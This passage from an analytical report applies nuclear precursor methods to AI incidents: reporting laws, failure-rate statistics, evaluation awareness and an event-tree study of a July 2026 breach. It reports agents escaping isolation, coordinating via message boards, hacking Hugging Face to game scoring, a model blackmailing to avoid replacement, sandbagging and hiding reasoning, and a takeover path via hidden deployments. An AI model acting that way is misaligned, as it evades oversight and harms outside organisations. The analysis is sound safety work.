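Estimating a frequency requires knowing how many times something happened, but the databases mostly count distinct incidents. For a facial recognition system that misidentifies several hundred people, McGregor and colleagues propose recording the first case as an incident and the others as variants, each with its own number after the incident's. Anyone who counts only incidents will then give a system that failed 400 times the same weight as one that failed once.

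Companies can also combine several similar incidents in one report to a regulator if they meet the deadline for the earliest one, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide from act legal, a network of law firms. This is sensible for a busy regulator, but an analyst would still need to know how many events each report covers.

Counting news stories overstates the number of incidents, because ten newspapers may cover one event. Researchers can use software to remove duplicates, but it may also merge two similar accidents at different companies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists the basic questions as unsolved, including when an incident begins and ends, and how to count harm that one model causes across many people or products.

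### What the law requires companies to report

Legal reporting duties could fill some of these gaps because they apply whether or not a journalist is interested. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed deadlines. Under *Article 73*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if someone died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of laws that protect individuals. High-risk uses include hiring, education and law enforcement.

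The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that led to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses do not count. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives early detection of risks as one aim of the reporting duty. Because the reports cover only incidents that have already caused harm, they can help regulators detect later accidents early, but not the first one.

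Article 73 does have features that a precursor analyst would want. The provider must investigate the incident, assess its risk, and tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. National authorities must pass every report to the European Commission, so one institution will have them all. But the collection will be incomplete, because providers of AI medical devices use Article 73 only to report breaches of fundamental rights. A death involving such a device would enter a different reporting system.

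California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The four kinds are:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their theft or alteration, if it results in death or injury;
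- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law reserves for dangers such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause covers an event that has harmed nobody, and it excludes deception in evaluations designed to elicit it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses California's definition but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. An earlier version of the act would have counted only events connected with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

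The AI Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. The code's deadlines, which act legal's guide also gives, resemble those in Article 73 but add a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights. The provider then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

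The table applies these rules to five hypothetical events that harm nobody.

| Event | Article 73 | EU code for general-purpose models | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update switches off an agent's permission check for 30 days | No report | No report | No report |
| An agent deletes a customer's database, and a backup restores it | No report | No report | No report |
| Thieves copy a frontier model's weights | No report | Report within 5 days | No report |
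| A model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in ordinary use | No report | Probably no report | Report if catastrophic risk is materially higher |
| A model does the same in a test designed to elicit it | No report | No report | No report |

The deception clause is the closest these laws come to a precursor rule, because developers have to judge whether an event made a catastrophe "materially" more likely. But the law sets no numerical threshold for "materially", whereas the NRC uses one in a million. Two companies could reasonably disagree about whether the same behavior must be reported, and each has a reason to decide that it doesn't.

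Without the exclusion for tests, the companies that tested hardest for deception would file the most reports and look the most dangerous. The exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception, so it might not have applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation. Even then, OpenAI would have had to report under this clause only if the agents had also deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

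### Which duties apply in December 2026

Only some of these rules apply to a company whose system fails in December 2026. SB 53 has been in force since the start of 2026, but the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and recent amendments to the AI Act did not delay them, according to the National Law Review.

Under Article 73, a company can owe reports on its high-risk systems before the rules that define those systems apply. The reporting duty became applicable on August 2, 2026, to providers of high-risk systems in certain regulated products, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation. But an amending law, in force since July 27 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed most duties on high-risk systems. *The AI Act Implementation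 Timeline* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, explains that the delay includes the rules on which systems are high-risk. These start to apply in December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 to AI in products such as toys and medical devices. The European Commission had also not published its final guidance on Article 73 when the think tank wrote the timeline. Few reports are likely under these conditions.

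Many reports will go to the Commission's AI Office. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the office now has sole authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and will receive serious incident reports. This should make it easier to compare a chatbot's failures with those of the model behind it.

### The nuclear duty to report failures

American nuclear plants have to report problems much earlier in the path to an accident. The NRC's rule, 10 CFR 50.73, gives a plant 60 days to report an event or condition that could have prevented a safety system from doing its job, even if the system was not needed at the time. The agency received 165 event reports in 2024, a year in which no reactor core was damaged. Under a definition like the one in the EU's AI Act, it would probably have received none.

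The permission check that was off for 30 days is like a broken generator, and none of the AI laws would require a company to report it. The nuclear rule depends on an agreed list of safety systems that each plant must have. AI developers have no such list, so regulators could not simply copy the rule. A regulator could instead ask each developer to name the safeguards it relies on and report whenever one stops working. This would produce a record of how often safeguards fail, even at developers whose safeguards are weak.

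*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Researchers disagree about how much companies should have to report. Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, favor mandatory reporting of all incidents and near misses. Bommasani and colleagues would start with a small set of tightly defined harms and add to it later, because overly broad criteria in other fields have made useful reports hard to find among the rest. They also cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years.

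A duty to report only failures of named safeguards would avoid some of this burden, because companies would not have to report every strange output. It would also suit a precursor program better than a duty based on a list of harms. The California report also suggests that developers could be exempt from some mandatory reports if they tested a model sufficiently before release and published a summary. This would make the data worse, because analysts would lose those reports from careful companies and could not check whether their testing had worked.

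Companies already collect much of the data a precursor program would need. Automated filters screen what goes into and comes out of a model, slower classifiers examine the flagged exchanges, and other software reviews batches of logs later. A blocked request is a record of a barrier that worked. But the number of flags depends on the filter's settings, so making the filter more sensitive may double the flags overnight even if users are sending the same requests. Automated monitoring also misses many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

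A legal duty to report does not guarantee full reporting either. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions. They expect reporting to work best when companies and regulators both want to reduce the risk, or when the law protects those who report. A developer that discovers its model deceiving it may want to fix the problem without a regulator finding out.

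### Why a doubling of reports can mean several things

The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = exposure × events per unit of exposure × share of events reported

Suppose companies run AI agents for 10 million hours in a year, and the agents overstep their permissions ten times per million hours. If people report one in ten of these events, there are 100 events and 10 reports. If one event in 1,000 ends in a serious accident, the expected number of accidents is 0.1 a year. The next year there are 20 reports. At least four explanations could account for the increase.

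| Explanation | Agent-hours | Events per million hours | Share reported | Events | Reports | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 million | 10 | 10% | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Reporting doubled | 10 million | 10 | 20% | 100 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Usage doubled | 20 million | 10 | 10% | 200 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Agents became less reliable | 10 million | 20 | 10% | 200 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Usage quadrupled and agents became more reliable | 40 million | 5 | 10% | 200 | 20 | 0.2 |

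A doubling in incident reports can have different causes that call for different responses, and no one can tell them apart from the reports alone. If people became twice as likely to report incidents, the danger is unchanged. If usage doubled, society should expect twice as many accidents, although each hour of use is as safe as before. If usage quadrupled while each hour became twice as safe, society should still expect twice as many accidents. An airline can separate these explanations with its flight counts and flight-recorder data.

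For AI, both the exposure and the share of incidents reported are usually unknown. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which graded developers on what they disclose. Developers scored lowest on downstream impact, which includes how people use the models, with an average of 15%. The California report suggests that companies hosting models regularly publish figures on downloads, queries or users. This would also help with open models, which anyone can download and run, because their developers often can't track usage.

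Query counts are still a crude measure of exposure. A question about a recipe carries no risk of a deleted database, so the best denominator for that accident is the number of hours agents had write access to live data. Developers of hosted agents could probably calculate this from their logs.

Analysts can sometimes estimate the share of events reported if two separate channels record them. Suppose a company's monitoring software finds 60 events and its customers report 20, including 12 that the software also found. The customers reported 20% of the events the software found. If they were equally likely to report the events it missed, their 20 reports are about 20% of all events, so the total is about 100. This estimate is too low if both channels tend to pick up the same conspicuous events, because that inflates the overlap. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor would be a poor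 pair, since both depend on the press.

### Forecasts from incident counts

A project that came out of a forecasting hackathon, published in January 2026, estimated that by 2030 the AI Incident Database could be adding 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year. The team fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts of events, to the database's yearly totals. In this model the expected total is multiplied by a constant factor each year, but the team let the factor change around 2021, when the count began to climb steeply. They gave recent years extra weight and scaled up the latest, incomplete year to allow for late reports. A second regression divided the total among types of risk, with the fastest growth in misuse, misinformation and failures of system safety.

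A sixfold rise over five years requires growth of about 43% a year, and an elevenfold rise requires about 62%. The team acknowledges that its model assumes endless growth, although incidents would probably level off once most people had adopted AI. In tests on 2022 to 2024, the model did not always beat a simple extension of the recent average, but it did much better in 2024, when the count jumped. Three years is a short test, and because the team used the errors from it to set the width of its forecast ranges, the test can't be used to check those ranges independently.

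The forecast is useful to a regulator deciding how many people to hire to read incident reports, but it is not a forecast of accident risk. The team partly recognizes this when it says that it predicts recorded incidents and not all harms. If AI use grows twentyfold by 2030 and reports grow elevenfold, incidents per use will have fallen, provided that people report the same share of incidents.

Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues (2026), in *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis*, tried to extract more than incident totals from news stories. They took stories from the OECD's archive, removed duplicates, and had a small language model identify the AI system involved, its purpose, the hazard, the people at risk and other details. They chose the language model by comparing three on 100 hand-labeled stories. A program then linked the extracted terms into a network of causes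 and harms that users can query. For example, a user can ask which hazards occur with a hiring tool, or trace a candidate's rejection back through poor model training to a data-labeling error.

Each link has a probability, which the researchers calculate by dividing the number of stories with both items by the number with the first:

P(second item | first item) = stories with both ÷ stories with the first

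(The paper reverses the order, writing this probability as the chance of the first item given the second.) These probabilities are shares of news stories. If four of ten stories about hiring tools mention poor training, the model gives 0.4, whether companies used such tools ten thousand times that year or ten million. An analyst can't multiply the 0.4 by the size of a loss to get a risk, because it applies only once an incident has happened and made the news. The model has an entry called "exposure", but the word is used as in climate research, for the conditions in which something can come to harm, not for the amount of use.

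The network could still help an analyst draw event trees, since it collects causes that journalists have linked to actual failures. Its probabilities are much less reliable. In one example, facial recognition falls into the EU's "unacceptable" risk category with probability 0.333, "minimal" with 0.333, and "high" and "limited" with 0.167 each. These are all multiples of one sixth, so they may come from as few as six stories. Two stories out of six give a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 78% for the true share. Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that a small or biased set of stories would make the results less reliable, and they recommend more varied sources, including expert reports. Their example program also warns the user to monitor any system whose "unacceptable" share reaches 30%. With six stories, a single misread article could decide whether the warning appears, because it takes two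 "unacceptable" stories to reach that threshold.

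## What AI evaluation findings can add to a risk estimate

An evaluation finding is a result from a deliberate test of an AI system, so the testers know how many times the system could have failed. Incident reports rarely include this number, which is the denominator of a failure rate. Nuclear analysts already rely on tests of this kind for emergency equipment that is seldom needed, such as standby diesel generators, which operators start regularly to test them.

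### Testing a safeguard before anyone needs it

Suppose 100 of the hypothetical two-barrier plants each test their generators once a month, and 12 of the year's 1,200 tests fail. The analyst estimates a failure probability of 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 1.7%, and puts the 1% on the generator branch of the event tree.

An AI evaluation can supply the same kind of figure. One safeguard against a harmful AI agent is the model's own restraint, which matters when the easiest way to finish a task is one the operator has not allowed. A tester can set up such a situation, run the agent n times, and count the k runs in which it oversteps, which gives an estimated failure probability of k/n. Testers can do the same for a filter that blocks dangerous requests or for software that monitors agents.

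The generator test is good evidence because the same machine would run in an emergency, the test start is much like a real one, and a test at one plant hardly affects a test at another. But a mechanic who oils the engine just before the test makes the generator look better than it would on a surprise start, and a generator that runs well for an hour may still fail on the second day of a blackout. AI evaluations have the same problems to a much greater degree.

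### The 122 runs of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. In 10 of the runs, an agent also took unsanctioned action on the live internet that targeted real people or organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

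Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%. The Wilson interval is a standard 95% range for a proportion, and it works better than a simple plus-or-minus when events are few:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The 95% Wilson interval for 10 out of 122, or 8%, runs from 4.5% to 14.4%. The 8% is a poor estimate to put on the branch for the model's restraint because it combines results from models that behaved very differently.

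| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI counted, over nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. If AISI had run Mythos 5 half as often, the combined rate would have been much lower, even though no model would have been safer.

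The test also differed from ordinary use because AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity, and had given the agents open internet access. It therefore resembles a plant with a degraded condition, and the results don't show how often the filters would have stopped the agents.

AISI had also chosen hard tasks and set some up wrongly, so that the agent believed no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models toward breaking rules, although some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. In its account of the tests, OpenAI notes that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. Hardly any customers give agents tasks like AISI's, whereas a generator's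 monthly test closely resembles what it would have to do in an emergency.

Finally, the Wilson formula assumes that runs are independent, and these were not. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. If three of the ten runs had gone wrong on their own and the other seven had followed from what earlier agents left behind, the rate of spontaneous overstepping would be 3 in 122, with an interval of about 0.8% to 7%. The spread from one agent to others is also a finding, because it is a common-cause failure, like the flood that disables both the generators and the pump.

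The test still puts a useful lower limit on the failure rate under these conditions. If Mythos 5 overstepped in only one such run in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one case in 43 runs would be about 4%. This argument relies only on one agent having overstepped on its own, so the links between runs do not weaken it.

An analyst also has to check what the testers counted before using a rate. In another series of cyber tests, AISI counted how often models cheated by taking shortcuts or breaking the rules to find the answer. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates for five models ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs, about four times its rate of unsanctioned internet actions in July. Cheating within a simulation and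 acting against real people belong on different branches, so using the cheating rate for both would overstate the danger to outsiders.

### When two evaluations disagree about a model

In September 2026 AISI published results for OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, again with the classifiers off but this time entirely in simulation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed an unsanctioned attack on simulated outside software, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%.

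OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the opposite ranking. The company simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better at staying within its authorized scope.

Both results can be correct, because a model's overall rate of misbehavior depends on how often it meets each kind of situation:

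overall rate = sum over situations of (share of tasks × rate of misbehavior in that situation)

Suppose ordinary tasks lead to 20 serious lapses per 100,000 with Sol and 10 with Astra. If one task in 100,000 resembles AISI's test, those tasks add about 0.06 lapses per 100,000 for Sol and 0.3 for Astra, so Astra is still much safer overall. If one task in 1,000 resembles it, they add about 6 for Sol and 29 for Astra, which brings the totals to 26 and 39 and makes Astra the more dangerous model. Neither evaluation measured the share of tasks that resemble AISI's test, and it probably differs between a security firm and an accounting office.

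The 29.2% rate also depends on details of the test. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgment, which it sometimes took as approval. AISI then rewrote the instructions to explicitly limit the scope to the listed local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. The rate under the stricter instructions would be more useful to an operator who states clearly what an agent may touch.

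### From a test to a deployment rate

Many evaluations find no failures. The 3/n rule then gives an upper limit on the failure rate. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) puts this limit at about 0.003% for 100,000 test conversations. At that rate, a billion conversations would include 30,000 failures, so clean tests cannot rule out a large number of failures once a model is in wide use.

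Analysts who want a single estimate can use a formula that never gives exactly zero. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, estimates the rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1) after K failures in N trials, which is the posterior mean under a Beta(½, ½) prior. After no failures in 100,000 conversations, this gives 0.0005%, a sixth of the upper limit. For a catastrophic failure, the upper limit is the safer figure to plan with.

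Testers can learn more from the same number of requests by measuring how close each one came to a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given request produces a harmful answer its elicitation probability. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts at the same request, the probability is 0.001, even though a single attempt would almost always look safe. They found that the highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of requests grows:

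−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

Here Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one request in n reaches or exceeds. The researchers estimated the constants C and k from the ten highest probabilities in a small test, then extended the line to more requests.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has at least 0.001. If Q is the elicitation probability that one in n requests reaches, −ln Q is 9.2 for n = 100 and 6.9 for n = 1,000, so a tenfold increase in n multiplies it by 0.75. If that pattern continues, −ln Q falls to 5.2 at 10,000 requests and 3.9 at 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.006 and 0.02. Putting each of the 1,000 test requests to the model once would almost certainly have produced no harmful answer, but 100,000 requests would probably include one that produces a harmful answer about one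 time in 50.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested this kind of forecast on several Claude models, using generated requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst one among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average miss was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the worst case about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on typical requests.

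The "deployments" in these experiments were larger sets of the same kind of request, at most 1,000 times the size of the test. They included no attackers who changed tactics after a refusal and no users with new kinds of tasks. The method therefore helps an analyst account for a larger number of requests but not for a change in what people ask.

Williams and colleagues instead built their tests from real usage. They took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the release, they checked real conversations the same way and compared the two rates of misbehavior. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the predictions used in the main analysis before looking at the real rates.

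Across 60 comparisons covering three releases, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model makes pointless web searches as if the search tool were a calculator. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation did not reproduce the real tools and settings well enough. With a perfect copy of that environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

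The researchers also compared their forecasts with the simplest alternative, assuming that each kind of misbehavior will be as common in the new model as in the old one. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds, but it was no better overall. It did better on the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least half, where it was closer for 8. Developers most want to know about these large changes, but nobody can tell beforehand which kinds of misbehavior will have them.

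Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly good for data two or three years old. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehavior most connected to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, than for the rest. This means predictions are weakest for the systems that could delete a database or attack a company. Williams and colleagues also left OpenAI's coding product and business customers out of this comparison, so the good results apply mainly to ordinary chat.

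### When a model recognizes the test

Unlike a generator, an AI model can sometimes recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked several models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Across pairs of one test and one real conversation, the best model rated the test transcript as the more likely test 83% of the time. People did so 92% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Models and people both found tests involving agents easier to spot.

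Recognizing a test can change a model's behavior a great deal. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional scenario in which it could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive, and asked it to consider whether the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This large gap does not prove that the belief caused the difference, because the runs may have differed in other ways.

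If r_aware and r_unaware are the two rates and a is the share of runs in which the model recognizes the test, the evaluation measures

measured rate = a × r_aware + (1 − a) × r_unaware

Based on the figures from the Anthropic experiment, the measured rate would be 31% if the model recognized the test half the time and 11% if it recognized the test 90% of the time. In both cases, the rate outside the test would be 55% if the model believed every real situation was real.

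The bias can also go the other way, because a model that thinks it is playing a hacking game may attack more freely than it would against a real company. AISI could not determine when the July agents understood that they were affecting real people, and its evidence so far is mixed. AISI calls simulation awareness the main limitation of its September results, so Astra's 29.2% could be too high or too low.

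Williams and colleagues found that simulations built from real conversations triggered evaluation awareness about as often as ordinary use did, and far less often than traditional evaluations. But researchers usually detect awareness by reading a model's written reasoning, so they miss cases where a model recognizes a test without writing that down. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could also deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when instructed to do so. Measured rates of awareness are therefore best read as lower limits.

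### Which branches evaluations can fill

Jackson and colleagues describe how Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how events depend on one another, can combine benchmark results, red-team exercises (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and incidents in one estimate. Evaluations are much more informative about some parts of such a network than others. For an agent that might attack outside systems, the parts are roughly as follows.

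| Part of the event tree | What an evaluation can supply | What analysts need from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| An agent meets a situation in which overstepping would help | Little, unless the test uses real tasks | Records of usage |
| The model oversteps | A rate for the situations tested | The share of real situations that resemble them |
| The filters miss it | A miss rate, if testers leave the filters on and try to defeat them | Evidence about methods invented since |
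| The attack works technically | A success rate in a simulated network | Differences from real networks |
| Nobody notices in time | Little, unless defenders take part | Exercises and incident records |

Evaluations are strongest where a model's ability decides the outcome. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that, in a later AISI test, GPT-6.2 Astra broke through a hardened simulated network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs put its success rate above about 78% with 95% confidence. A setup error gave the models more initial access to the network than AISI had intended, so the result estimates the chance of success once an attacker is already inside. The chance of getting in belongs on a separate branch of the event tree.

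The simulation did not test the defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as warning that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. An analyst who assigned a probability of 100% to every later branch would be assuming that no defenders were watching.

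Testing each safeguard separately also doesn't show how often they fail together. Suppose a model oversteps in 6% of runs and a filter misses 5% of dangerous activity overall. If the two failures were independent, the model would overstep without being blocked in 0.3% of runs. But the model may disguise its actions best in the runs where it oversteps, and if the filter missed half of those, the figure would be 3%. Testers could estimate this by running the developers' filters over the recorded runs in which an agent overstepped and counting how many the filters would have blocked. The count would be approximate, since an agent that was blocked might have tried something else.

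## Scoring an AI incident and updating the estimate

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face began as an evaluation. OpenAI and outside investigators have published detailed accounts of it, so an analyst can apply the whole precursor method to the breach, from naming an end state to revising an estimate.

### How a test became a breach

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to exploit known flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran with reduced safeguards, got around the controls that were meant to keep them off the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

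The longer technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that the trouble had started two months before the breach.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note for other agents on a service that OpenAI provides for downloading software |
| May 26 | Agents use the same service to reach the internet, and at about this time an internal team notices |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to the test and to the agents' message board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
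| July 5–6 | After the service crashes, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of it, and close the routes they know about |
| July 7–8 | Tests resume, and agents reach the internet by a new route within about a day |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| July 19–20 | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover its agents' part in the breach, and it stops the tests |

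Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board in early July, although responders had found it on June 27.

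Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from the safety group Redwood Research then went to OpenAI's offices to study the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 found a new message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Most of them had started with tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway, but believed an automated check would reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the automated check.

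### Naming the end state

If the end state is a break-in at an outside company, the event is an accident and its score is 1. To treat it as a precursor, an analyst has to choose a worse end state. One example is agents under test keeping control of an outside company's production systems for 30 days. Hugging Face stores models and data that much of the industry uses, so a month of control would leave plenty of time for tampering. This definition is also specific enough that two analysts would probably agree on whether the end state had occurred.

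Others have a different end state in mind. Cotra (2026), one of the METR investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. In the path she describes, agents set up a hidden deployment inside the AI company, disable the systems that would find it, and draw in more capable models as the company hands them more of its work.

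Cotra's 50% measures how far along this path the agents seemed to be, not the probability that they would reach the end of it. If a nuclear plant has two barriers against core damage and one of them, its generators, has failed, the plant is halfway along the path, but its chance of core damage may still be only 5%. Hugging Face's defenders are not a barrier on Cotra's path, because the hidden agents would be at OpenAI. The same breach therefore needs a separate tree and score for each end state.

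### The barriers that failed and those that held

For the 30-day end state, the barriers were roughly these.

| Barrier | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The models' own restraint | Agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway | Failed |
| Filters and reviews that protect OpenAI's products | OpenAI had left them out of the test | Absent |
| Isolation from the internet and from other agents | Agents got around both | Failed |
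| OpenAI's response to early alerts | Staff let the test continue in June and resumed it in July | Failed |
| Hugging Face's access controls | Agents gained administrator-level access | Failed |
| The limited length of the agents' runs | Many runs ended on July 12, and activity fell | Partly held |
| Hugging Face's response | It cut the agents off about two days after they broke in | Held |
| OpenAI's later response | It stopped the tests on July 20 | Held |

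OpenAI says that its standard instructions and software setup can cut a model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Those are early results from OpenAI's own experiments, and METR's agreed scope excluded how well the safeguards worked. Even if an analyst accepts the results, they bear on how often such a breach would begin in ordinary use and don't reduce the score of a breach that has already happened without the product filters.

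OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the monitor's developers now know what to look for. An earlier alert would also address only part of the failure, since staff received an alert on June 27 and let the test continue. The company now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and credit for the new monitor should depend on whether staff do so.

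### Drawing the event tree

The tree starts on July 11, with the agents inside Hugging Face. As in a nuclear analysis, the barriers that failed get a failure probability of 1, and the others keep some chance of failing. The agents remain for 30 days only if their runs continue or new runs replace them, Hugging Face fails to remove them, and OpenAI fails to stop them. Nobody knows these three probabilities, so the table uses an optimistic and a pessimistic value for each.

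| After the break-in | Each barrier fails 1 time in 10 | Each barrier fails 1 time in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The runs end and the attack dies out | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Agents continue, and Hugging Face removes them | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Hugging Face fails, and OpenAI stops them | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 |
| Agents keep control for 30 days | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 |

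The two scores differ by a factor of 125. As with the pump in the two-barrier plant, one success is little evidence of which is closer to the truth. An analyst who began with no opinion about a barrier and saw it hold once would put its failure probability at 1/3 (a Beta(1, 1) prior updated with one success). Multiplying across three such barriers gives 1/27, or about 0.037.

Analysts could also disagree about the number of barriers. Many agents' runs stopped at the same moment on July 12, and METR does not know why. Other agents were still working inside Hugging Face on July 13. An analyst could reasonably count this barrier as failed, which would leave two barriers and raise the scores to 0.01 and 0.25. NRC analysts face the same problem when they decide how much credit to give a crew for an action it might have taken.

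An analyst could have scored the June 27 alert in the same way. Agents had already reached the internet by then, so five barriers remained: OpenAI's response to the alert, Hugging Face's access controls, and the three in the tree. The score is 1 in 100,000 if each barrier fails one time in ten, and about 3 in 100 if each fails half the time. Both are above the 1 in a million at which the NRC calls an event a precursor. Under a rule like that, the decision to continue the test would have gone to a second analyst and a manager, as every NRC candidate does, instead of being left to the staff on call.

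### When the barriers share a cause

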